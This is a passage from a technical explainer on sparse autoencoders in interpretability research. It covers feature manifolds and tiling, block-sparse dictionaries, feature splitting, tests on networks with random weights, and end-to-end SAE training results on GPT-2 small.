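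The encoder may explain the difference. A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a high threshold selects a narrow arc. But if lengths vary, a vector of length 2 that is 60° away from the latent's direction gets a score of 1.0, while a vector of length 0.5 pointing straight along it gets only 0.5. No threshold makes the latent active for the short vector but not the long one. This is less of a problem for TopK, which compares the latents' scores with one another, because lengthening a vector raises all the scores together. Michaud and colleagues tested only L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, so their result may be too optimistic for TopK.

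Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in trained SAEs. Latents that tile a manifold finely should have neighbours that point almost the same way. In Gemma Scope, few latents had such close neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, all of those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were more common in SAEs for InceptionV1, an image classifier, though some may have been plain duplicates. The Gemma Scope result is evidence against very fine tiling, but it doesn't rule out coarse tiling, because even eight evenly spaced directions around a circle have neighbours at a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

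The evidence on $\alpha$ is hard to use. Michaud and colleagues inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 from the densities of Gemma Scope latents, which fall as rank to the power of −0.57 or −0.74. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and the number of features found would grow in proportion to $N$ whatever $\beta$ is. This reading is more reassuring, but it still assumes that latents have the same densities as features.

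### Curves in a language model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied manifolds in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sets of prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature outside or a person's age, and plotted the last token's activation vectors. Days of the week formed a circle, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl, with hue varying around it.

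These shapes affect what the model writes. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation vector in small steps along a straight line from the average for one value to the average for the next, the probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly. This is weaker evidence that the model treats the quantity as continuous, because gradually replacing a "Wednesday" feature with a "Thursday" feature would probably produce a smooth change too.

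An SAE could represent such a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, or it could tile the manifold. To find out when each happens, they built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each data point was a 128-dimensional sum of points on four of these manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs on this data, with 512 latents and $k$ between 3 and 25, and measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each manifold.

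The result depended strongly on $k$. With very few active latents, the SAEs split each manifold across unrelated groups of latents, which they also used for other manifolds. Capture was best near $k = 4$. With more active latents, many overlapping latents were active for the same point and each gave less information about the point's position, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. The best $k$ also depends on the measure, since it was easiest to tell which latents belonged to the same manifold when $k$ was about 8 to 16.

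They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and mostly between 64 and 256 active per token. The SAEs preserved the manifolds but did not capture them compactly. On average, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold needed, a sign of dilution. Individual latents mostly covered one stretch of a curve, such as a single day of the week. The boundaries between latents depended on the design. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and L1 SAEs by straight cuts, as expected from their encoders.

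Some of these pieces may be real features. Among their latents for years, most SAEs had some for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A model that processes years as digits could well represent the last digit separately, so having several latents for one curve is not always a mistake.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another and found that individual latents matched poorly, but the latents on a given manifold together gave very similar coordinates. Tiling would explain this, because a circle can be cut into equal arcs starting from any point. Tiling may also explain some of the differences between SAEs trained from different random starting weights.

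Tiling does less harm if the latents can be grouped back together. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by how strongly each pair tends to activate together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error in scientific writing. Similarity between the latents' directions was a poor guide to which ones belonged together. Bhalla and colleagues call the grouping an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to several things at once.

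### Dictionaries made of blocks

A more direct response is to build the dictionary from small groups of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such models block-sparse featurizers. Bushnaq is one of the paper's authors. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

where each block $D_g$ holds $b$ directions and $z_g$ holds $b$ numbers, which can be positive or negative. The sparsity limit applies to the number of active blocks. Once a block is active, all its directions are available.

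This removes the reason to tile a circle, because one block of two directions reproduces every point exactly and leaves no error for more blocks to reduce. The length of $z_g$ is 1 everywhere on the circle, so extra blocks can't lower a penalty on that length either.

Fel and colleagues tried three versions. The first keeps the $k$ blocks whose $z_g$ is longest. The second also keeps the directions within each block at right angles and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. The third replaces the fixed $k$ with a penalty on the lengths of the $z_g$. On artificial sums of manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of a manifold's variance on average, compared with about 53% for a single latent of a TopK SAE. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE, because no single direction can reproduce a circle and the data came from the same model of manifolds that inspired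 the method.

The results on DINOv3, a vision model, are better evidence because nobody designed its activations to suit blocks. Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label stands for several directions. It takes about 664 bits to specify which 64 of 32,768 latents are active, but only 164 to specify which 16 of 8,192 blocks are. Describing the numbers inside the blocks also takes bits, and more of them for larger blocks. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks could have 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

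Fel and colleagues also revisited InceptionV1's well-known curve-detecting neurons. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, as do the SAE latents that other researchers had found for the same layer. But a single block covered every orientation. Most of its variance came from three periodic patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times per full turn. The pattern that repeats twice explains why some curve neurons respond similarly to a curve and its upside-down version.

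In Bushnaq's example, a block could find the plane that contains "tree" and "size", but it could not identify which two axes in that plane the network uses, because rotating the axes within the block changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Fel and colleagues choose axes by how much the activations vary along them, and these may not match the network's own variables. A block also takes up one of the $k$ places on every token where it is active, so a dense variable uses as many places as before. All of these tests used vision models, so it's unclear how well blocks would work on the manifolds in Llama.

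### Feature splitting

The question of granularity arose when Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same activations. A smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while larger ones had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Similarly, a smaller SAE had one latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while larger ones had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra.

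Bricken and colleagues suggested that the network might have a huge number of very specific features, which small SAEs summarise. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* suggests instead that the network may have separate features for the word "the", for mathematical prose and for topology, and that a larger SAE has room for more of their combinations. On this view, the latents should get more specific as the dictionary grows, even if the network's features don't.

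If so, the direction of a combined latent should be close to a sum of simpler ones, and a penalty on overlapping directions should do little harm. A commenter tried such a penalty on an SAE for a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with almost the same L0. This suggests that an SAE does not need many of its overlapping directions. However, the commenter called it a quick first experiment and did not check whether the new latents matched the network's features better.

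Dorrell shows that under an L1 penalty, if the dictionary is wide enough, the loss is lowest when features are split so far that each input activates at most one latent. This is because whenever two latents with different directions are active on the same input, a single latent pointing along their sum would have a lower penalty, as with the giraffe.

Two inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray, a straight line that starts at the decoder's offset. The number of useful latents is therefore the number of rays that contain an input more than $\lambda/2$ from the offset. When $\lambda$ is very small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell tested this with 30 latents and data in the shape of a cross. The offset settled in the middle of the cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. The opposite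 pairs of latents that SAEs form for dense variables are the one-dimensional case, since only two rays start from a point in the middle of a line.

Real activations are unlikely to lie on a few rays, even if the network's features are discrete. If a network has two features whose strengths vary independently, every ratio between them is a different ray, so a wide enough SAE would learn a separate latent for each input. Feature splitting is therefore poor evidence that concepts can be subdivided indefinitely, since training favours splitting whether or not they can. No SAE in use is anywhere near this limit, but the example shows that enlarging a dictionary isn't enough to make it converge on the network's features.

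### The case against assuming discrete features

In a personal essay, Google DeepMind researcher Lewis Smith doubts that a network's whole computation consists of directions that each have one simple meaning. He thinks the much weaker claim, that networks represent many things as directions, is well supported. Researchers rarely defend the stronger claim outright, but he thinks they rely on it when they try to make a model safe by listing all its features.

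Smith first questions the idea of a simple concept. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be a separate unit or a variation on "dog". We can divide or combine most concepts like this, so there may be no correct list for an SAE to find. If so, a longer list isn't necessarily a better explanation. A large SAE might list every coloured shape instead of listing colours and shapes separately. Smith compares this to Borges's character Funes, who gives every number its own name and so has no number system.

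He also argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Over a whole dataset, many of these latents appeared to have a narrower meaning. Someone who read only their strongest examples would have described them too narrowly. Other variables, such as a counter inside a loop, may have no meaning in terms of the input or output.

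Finally, a network may use knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly. A chess program can follow the rule for moving a knight without having a "knight" feature for that rule, because the knowledge may be spread over many small mechanisms. Its choice of move may also depend on a long search rather than on any single variable.

These points weaken the case for a complete list of features, but they don't show that features are continuous. The argument about dogs concerns our concepts, and a network could still have a definite set of directions that don't match our words well. The chess example is about whether a feature exists at all. Smith himself thinks SAEs can be useful without the strong claim, for example to find worrying behaviour, as long as nobody treats the list as complete.

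### The case for discrete features

The best argument that features are separate units comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a list of $M$ "atomic" features, and that no small group of these directions comes close to cancelling out. They prove that if the features occur in all combinations and with varied strengths, any other dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly needs at least $K$ active latents, and one with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$.

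They explain the idea with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for the pair, but would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement" to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are just as short to use and cover more situations.

Dorrell's result seems to contradict this, because a very wide dictionary can describe every input with one latent. The two are consistent because the theorem excludes dictionaries with nearly identical directions, which a finely tiled dictionary must have. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on active latents and no L1 penalty, so once the SAE has enough latents for an exact reconstruction, it gains nothing from using fewer. The theory therefore describes what happens if features are discrete and tiling doesn't occur. Whether real activations meet these conditions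 is an empirical question.

Peng and colleagues derive from these assumptions that an SAE too small to hold every feature should still learn the most common ones, and that larger SAEs should keep them and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs of the same size trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

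However, the matching rule was lenient. It counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45°. If two SAEs each cover the same circle with four or more evenly spaced latents, every direction in one will have a match in the other, regardless of how the two sets are rotated. The test on directions therefore can't distinguish discrete features from a continuous curve that each SAE covers with a few latents.

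A second test, which compared when latents are active, is harder for tiles to pass. A latent that covers a quarter of a circle and one that covers a sixteenth would have a correlation of at most about 0.5, well below the required 0.7. In the two SAEs with 4,096 latents, 60% and 66% of the latents still had matches in all the larger SAEs. Larger SAEs also had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, whereas the groups produced by k-means, a standard clustering method, kept getting smaller as their number grew. This is good evidence that common latents don't simply break into ever smaller pieces, but weaker evidence about the rare latents that make up most of a large dictionary.

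The most surprising prediction was that broad latents should reappear after they split. With 2,048 latents, the best latent for texts starting with "a" was active on only 24% of those starting with "ab" and 34% of those starting with "ap". With 131,072 latents, it was active on 95% of the "ab" texts and 93% of the "ap" texts, and the dictionary also had separate latents for "ab" and "ap".

However, the larger SAEs also had more active latents per input, 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the broad latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. Splitting may therefore depend more on a low limit on active latents than on dictionary size. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that a low L0 makes SAEs mix features.

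Peng and colleagues also argue that discrete features could account for the evidence from manifolds. If discrete features tend to be active together in the right proportions, their sums can trace a curve even when their directions are unrelated. In their embedding models, small sets of latents reproduced the curves for dates and colours, and the colour latents also responded to colour names and images. They have not yet tested the theory on residual streams, where Bhalla and colleagues found dilution.

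As with colours and shapes, the choice between a curved feature and a set of overlapping discrete ones depends on how later layers use the activation vector. If they compute with a day's position on a circle representing the week, for instance to work out which day comes three days after Friday, the circle is the better unit. Seven separate latents are a fair description if each later component responds to only one day.

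## How does end-to-end training work, and what did its first test find?

The standard SAE loss does not depend on how later layers use the activation vector. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed training SAEs to preserve the network's output instead. They tested the idea mainly on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019.

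### Variance and importance

Squared error penalizes errors of the same size equally in every direction, whether or not later layers use that direction. Suppose an activation vector contains a feature of size 2 that no later layer uses, and another of size 0.2 that determines whether the network predicts "he" or "she". Under the standard loss with $\lambda = 0.5$, a latent for the first feature reduces the loss by $(2 - 0.25)^2$, or about 3.06, each time the feature is active. The second feature is smaller than $\lambda/2$, so it gets no latent.

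Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it helps explain how the network behaves on its training distribution. They accept that squared error would do no harm if activations contained only a small, fixed set of features, since the SAE would find the important ones along with the rest. But they worry that if an SAE can keep lowering its error by dividing latents further (feature splitting), it may use up its dictionary on distinctions that don't affect the network's predictions. They also cite earlier evidence that a significant part of some features' effect on the output passes through the SAE's reconstruction error, which means the latents missed something the network uses.

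An SAE with these faults would tell us more about the dataset than about the network.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Researchers have tested this worry by training SAEs on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any sensible latents must come from patterns in the text or the network's basic design.

Sam Marks described one such test in the 2023 discussion of Bushnaq's argument. He and his collaborators trained SAEs on the feed-forward layers of Pythia-70m, then randomised the model's weights and trained new SAEs on it. The new SAEs looked bad. Their most interesting latents each responded to a single token, such as "man", and most of the others were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. When the researchers kept the trained input vectors for each token and randomised everything else, the best latents responded to a few related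 tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". Bricken and colleagues had found much the same in a one-layer model whose weights they shuffled.

These results were reassuring about SAEs in general, but if a random network can produce dense latents, finding them in a trained network doesn't prove that the network learned to use a dense variable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the main versions, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream and sampled 100 latents from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent.

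In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector in the trained network with fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance. Model size explains part of the conflict with Marks's result. He used the smallest Pythia model, and Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones at that size. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

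A short calculation shows how a random network can give interpretable latents. Suppose each input vector is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is a sparse sum with the same $z$ and new directions, so an SAE may be able to find the same variables after a random layer as before it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments the outputs of small random networks still looked sparse. Heap and colleagues left open whether random transformers only preserve the sparse structure of language or also add some of their own.

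The latents did differ in a way the scores didn't measure. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represent more abstract things. In random networks, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores are poor evidence that SAEs find something extra in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing extra there.

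Measuring the computation between latents better separates trained networks from random ones. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) put one SAE at the input of a feed-forward layer and another at its output. They measured how much each active output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. Strong connections were rarer in trained networks than in random ones. The difference was fairly small for standard SAEs, but it grew when they added a penalty on the connections during training. So standard latents fit the network's computations a little better than chance, with a lot of room for improvement.

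*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises part of the SAE instead of the network. SAEs whose directions or activation patterns had to stay at or near random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and normal ones scored 0.72. One of these versions was only partly random, because its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which left a component of up to 0.6 in each direction free to learn. Even so, the usual scores can't show whether an SAE has learned the network's features.

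End-to-end training has not passed the random-weights test either. A network with random weights also has an output, and an SAE could learn to preserve it. The method has the narrower advantage that, in a trained network, the loss depends on what the later layers do with the reconstruction.

### The three losses

Braun and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE. All have a ReLU encoder and dictionary directions of length one, and they differ only in their loss. Let $a_l$ be the original activation vector at layer $l$, where the SAE sits, and $\hat{a}_l$ the SAE's reconstruction. A local SAE has the standard loss, the squared error $\lVert a_l - \hat{a}_l \rVert_2^2$ plus the L1 penalty $\varphi \sum_i f_i$. (The weight $\varphi$ takes the place of $\lambda$. Braun and colleagues choose a sparsity coefficient and divide it by the number of entries in the activation vector, which is 768 in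 GPT-2 small.)

The plain end-to-end SAE has no squared-error term. Let $y$ be the network's original probabilities for the next token, and $\hat{y}$ the probabilities it gives when it continues from the reconstruction. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi \sum_i f_i$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. If the network originally gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the reconstruction changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.1. The SAE is trained to match the network's own prediction, not the actual next token in the text, so correcting the network's mistakes does not reduce the loss.

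The third version adds the squared errors at later layers, which Braun and colleagues call downstream reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}_k - a_k \rVert_2^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $a_k$ is the original vector at a later layer $k$, and $\hat{a}_k$ is the vector the network computes there from the reconstruction. The weight $\beta$ controls how closely the later activations have to match. The loss still has no error term for layer $l$ itself.

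An approximation shows what the KL divergence changes. Suppose a feature has size $s$ and its latent has the value $a$. When the error is small and nothing else is wrong, the KL divergence is roughly $\frac{1}{2}h(s - a)^2$, where $h$ measures how strongly the output responds to changes along the feature's direction. This feature's share of the loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h(s - a)^2 + \varphi a$$

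which is smallest at $a = s - \varphi/h$. If $s$ is less than $\varphi/h$, the best value is zero. The local loss gives the same formula with $h$ fixed at 2 for every direction, so the end-to-end loss in effect replaces a constant with the network's own sensitivity.

In the example with "he" and "she", the feature of size 2 has an $h$ of zero because no later layer uses it. A latent for it would add to the penalty without reducing the rest of the loss, so an end-to-end SAE should leave it out. At $\varphi = 0.5$, the feature of size 0.2 gets a latent if its $h$ is above 2.5. If its $h$ is 20, the latent's best value is 0.175, close to the true size.

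### One training step

Each training example is a text of 1,024 tokens. The network first processes the text as usual, which gives the original activation vectors and next-token probabilities. The SAE then encodes and decodes each token's activation vector at the chosen layer.

The remaining layers then run on the reconstructions instead of the original vectors. Attention lets a token use information from earlier tokens, so a poor reconstruction of one token can change the predictions at many later ones. The KL divergence includes those effects, whereas the local loss measures only the size of the error at the token itself.

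Finally, the training algorithm traces the loss back through the later layers to compute how each SAE weight contributed to it, and adjusts those weights slightly. The network's weights stay frozen. If they could change too, the network might adapt to the SAE, and the latents would explain a different network from the one we started with. An earlier method, codebook features, trained the network along with its dictionary because performance was poor otherwise.

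The extra passes through the later layers make training slower. On one A100 GPU, an SAE for layer 6 took 4 hours 45 minutes to train with the local loss and about 11 hours 20 minutes with either end-to-end loss. At layer 2, which has more layers after it, the times were 3 hours 45 minutes and about 12 and a half hours.

### Fewer active latents for the same predictions

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE had 46,080 latents, 60 times the dimension of the stream, and was trained on 400,000 texts, or about 410 million tokens. They varied the sparsity coefficient to get SAEs with different L0s. At layer 6, they studied in detail three SAEs that increased cross-entropy by similar amounts. The table also includes two others whose L0 is close to the downstream version's.

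| SAE at layer 6 | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Local, lower L0 | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, higher L0 | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

GPT-2 small has a cross-entropy of 3.139 without an SAE. When inserting an SAE raises this by 0.145, the probability the model gives the actual next token falls by about 13% on (geometric) average. At that increase, the local SAE needed 69.4 active latents per token (its L0), and the plain end-to-end SAE needed 27.5. When all three types had an L0 of around 40, the probability fell by about 20% with the local SAE and 9% with the plain end-to-end one.

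At layer 6, both types of end-to-end SAE had less than 45% of the local SAEs' cross-entropy increase at any given L0 between 50 and 300. At layer 2, with an L0 of about 18, the increases were 0.101 for the local SAE, 0.043 for the plain end-to-end SAE and 0.039 for the downstream version. The difference was proportionally smaller at layer 10, where the increases were 0.202 for the local SAE, 0.131 for the plain version and 0.144 for the downstream version, and the local SAE had a slightly higher L0 than the others. Braun and colleagues ran fewer tests on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on simple children's stories, but a plain end-to-end SAE also did clearly better than a local one there.

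The downstream version did slightly better than the plain one at layer 2. This is odd because the downstream loss has an extra term, so its training is less focused on the output. The plain loss may be harder to optimise, or its settings may have needed more tuning.

The number of live latents is weaker evidence than L0. Braun and colleagues found that higher learning rates leave fewer latents alive with little loss in performance, and the end-to-end SAEs had larger gradients, which probably have a similar effect. The plain end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 39.7 preserved the output much better than the local SAE with an L0 of 42.8, but it also had more live latents.

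The comparison was otherwise fair to the local SAEs. Braun and colleagues chose the design and training settings to suit the local SAEs, then reused them for the end-to-end SAEs, except for the learning rates, which they chose separately. Enlarging the local dictionary to 76,800 latents or doubling the training data made no noticeable difference, so the extra computing time for end-to-end training doesn't explain the gap.

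Braun and colleagues conclude that local SAEs must be learning features that aren't the most important for explaining the network's performance. Part of the gap could also come from latents that have the right directions but the wrong sizes. However, correcting the sizes recovered only a small part of the lost performance in Wright and Sharkey's experiment, so if GPT-2 is similar, the choice of latents would explain most of the gap.

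These 2024 results come from a small model, and all the SAEs used an L1 penalty. They don't show how much a TopK or JumpReLU SAE on a much larger model would gain from the same change of loss function.

### The Goodhart objection

End-to-end training optimises something very close to cross-entropy increase, which was a common test of SAE quality. Braun and colleagues themselves raise the objection that, under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They answer that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to aim for that directly.

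This is a good defence of the target, but training an SAE to preserve the network's output makes its success at doing so less useful as evidence. If a local SAE preserves the output well, that is a sign that it captured what the network uses, because it wasn't trained to preserve the output. For an end-to-end SAE, the same score is mostly evidence that training worked. The SAE might preserve the output in a way that has little to do with how the network normally produces it, and only other tests can rule that out.

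Braun and colleagues tested whether the latents were still interpretable. For about 200 latents from each SAE, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation based on five passages where the latent was most active, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used it to predict the latent's activations on other strongly activating passages. At a similar L0, the downstream version scored about the same as the local SAE at all three layers. At a similar cross-entropy increase, it scored 0.08 higher than the local SAE at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10.

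So there is no sign that the downstream version lost interpretability in exchange for performance. However, Heap and colleagues later showed that such scores are weak evidence that latents reflect anything the network learned. The gains at a similar cross-entropy increase may also be due to sparsity, since the downstream SAEs had about half the L0 of the local ones.

### What the dictionaries contained

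Latents in the local dictionaries had closer neighbours. At layer 6, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.04 higher in the local SAE than in the downstream version, and 0.166 higher than in the plain end-to-end SAE. The number of live latents didn't explain the difference. Close neighbours are a rough sign of feature splitting.

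To see what the splitting looked like, Braun and colleagues mapped the layer 6 latents, placing those with similar directions close together. In one region, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the downstream version's latents responded to "by" or "from" in many different contexts. In another region, the local SAE had 67 latents that raise the probability of words such as "However" and "Finally" at the start of a sentence, while the downstream version had 3.

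These examples fit the idea that local SAEs use latents for distinctions the network barely needs. But the pattern was reversed in one region, where the downstream version had 48 latents, mostly for the marker that separates documents, and the local SAE had only 2. It is hard to see why the network's predictions would need so many distinctions about a single marker.

Another region of the map had latents for positions late in the text, 91 from the local SAE and 18 from the downstream SAE. The downstream SAE may have lost some information about position, which is one of the variables that dense latents track in Gemma. But Braun and colleagues could not rule out that it represented the same information with fewer latents, or with latents elsewhere on the map.

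### Different routes to the same output

At layer 6 of GPT-2, the plain end-to-end SAE preserved the model's predictions as well as the local SAE did, while using fewer than half as many active latents. But its reconstructions led to much larger errors in the activations of every later layer, so the model was reaching similar predictions through different computations.

The L1 penalty can encourage this. Suppose the network predicts a word by putting 4 units along a direction $v$, and each unit raises the word's score by 1. Suppose a second direction $w$, at right angles to $v$, would raise the score by 2 per unit, but the network doesn't use it on this text. The SAE can preserve the prediction with either a latent along $v$ at a value of 4 or a latent along $w$ at a value of 2. The KL divergence is zero in both cases, but the penalty is $4\varphi$ for $v$ and only $2\varphi$ for $w$, so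 the end-to-end loss is lower for the direction the network wasn't using.

The local loss would prevent this mistake, because replacing $4v$ with $2w$ leaves a squared error of $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$. The downstream term prevents it similarly. The residual stream carries both directions forward, so if the next layer adds the same vector in either case, the error there is also 20. Any weight above $\varphi/10$ on that error makes $v$ the better choice.

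An SAE can also take a shortcut by shrinking its whole reconstruction, which cuts the L1 penalty in proportion. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, and this undoes much of the damage. At layer 6, excluding the first token of each text, the plain end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were on average only 31% as long as the originals, compared with 56% for the downstream version and 92% for the local SAE. The rescaling can't undo all the damage, because later layers add their own outputs to the stream, and these are now too large relative to the shrunken reconstruction.

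Shrinkage accounts for a lot of the error in later layers. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations to the same length before comparing them, both kinds of end-to-end SAE had much lower error. But the plain version still had the highest error, so its activations also pointed in different directions.

With the downstream term, errors in later layers nearly matched the local SAE's, while L0 and cross-entropy stayed close to the plain end-to-end SAE's. This removes most of the problem for the same training time. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) also attributes the problem to the many paths through the model. It combines KL divergence with squared error in a short fine-tune of a local SAE, which takes less compute.

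But the downstream term has a drawback, which Braun and colleagues acknowledge. Squared error at later layers gives more weight to high-variance directions, just as it does at the SAE's own layer. If the network never reads or overwrites a direction, the residual stream carries it to every later layer, so leaving it out adds to the error at each one. How strongly this pushes unimportant features back into the dictionary depends on $\beta$. Braun and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 at layer 10, but didn't explore these settings much.

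### Different latents from each random seed

Training a plain end-to-end SAE from a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order, also produces quite different latents. L0 and cross-entropy increase hardly changed between seeds. But when Braun and colleagues compared each latent's direction with its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed, the matches were poor for plain end-to-end SAEs and good for the other two types.

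A commenter on the paper's online summary wondered whether this was as bad as it looked. Encoders trained from different seeds might still detect the same features on the same tokens. The runs would then differ only in the decoder directions that write those features into the activation vector, and these might be free to vary without much effect on the output.

The commenter later checked this by comparing the sets of tokens on which latents were active, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. The sets overlapped much less between seeds for plain end-to-end SAEs than for the others, which confirms that plain end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds differ in what they detect as well as in what they write.

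This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read such a dictionary as a list of the network's own features. If two quite different dictionaries preserve the output equally well, preserving the output isn't enough to identify those features. The shortcuts in the previous examples may be part of the reason, since a network has many of them and different starting weights could lead to different ones. The downstream term, which blocks such shortcuts, also restored the agreement between seeds, which fits this explanation.

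However, local SAEs are less stable than this comparison suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) matched the latents of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Good matches existed for 42% of the latents in Pythia-160m and only 30% in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind Braun and colleagues used, were more stable, and so were smaller dictionaries. The good agreement between local SAEs in GPT-2 may therefore be due as much to the penalty and dictionary size as to the local loss.

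The unstable latents in ordinary SAEs also seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. As a group, the unstable latents also covered much the same subspace in each run, but the SAEs divided it up differently.

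Unimportant latents are a less plausible explanation for the instability of plain end-to-end SAEs, because training keeps a latent active only if it helps preserve the output. The latents might still cover the same subspaces across seeds, but Braun and colleagues compared individual directions, which can't reveal that kind of agreement.

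## Does end-to-end training recover features that are not sparse?

End-to-end training should help an SAE find a dense feature that is small but important. But it does not push the SAE to represent several dense features separately, because the loss still contains the sparsity penalty.

In Bushnaq's animal-drawing network, one "giraffe" latent and 25 separate latents produce exactly the same reconstruction, so the later layers receive the same vector and draw the same giraffe. The KL divergence and the error at every later layer are zero in both cases, but the L1 penalty is five times smaller for the single latent.

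The unicorn example shows that the network uses the fifty variables, but it doesn't help end-to-end training recover them either, because the loss compares outputs only on the training data, which contains no unicorns. Braun and colleagues' definition of functional importance also refers only to the training distribution.

Replacing the L1 penalty doesn't remove the problem either. The end-to-end SAEs in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) have no penalty term, but they use TopK with the same number of active latents, $k$, as the ordinary SAEs in the comparison. When more than $k$ relevant variables are on at once, the SAE can preserve the output exactly only if some latents represent combinations of variables. When fewer are on, latents for combinations and latents for separate variables give the same loss.

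### Six variables, three of which matter

Suppose a layer represents six independent variables. Each is on for half of all inputs and, when on, adds a vector of length one at right angles to the others. The variables form 64 combinations, but only three of the variables affect the network's output, so an end-to-end SAE needs to distinguish only the eight combinations of those three.

With a separate latent for each of the three relevant variables, the latents add up to 1.5 on average. With a latent for each combination, the total for an input is the square root of the number of relevant variables that are on. Averaged over the eight cases, this is

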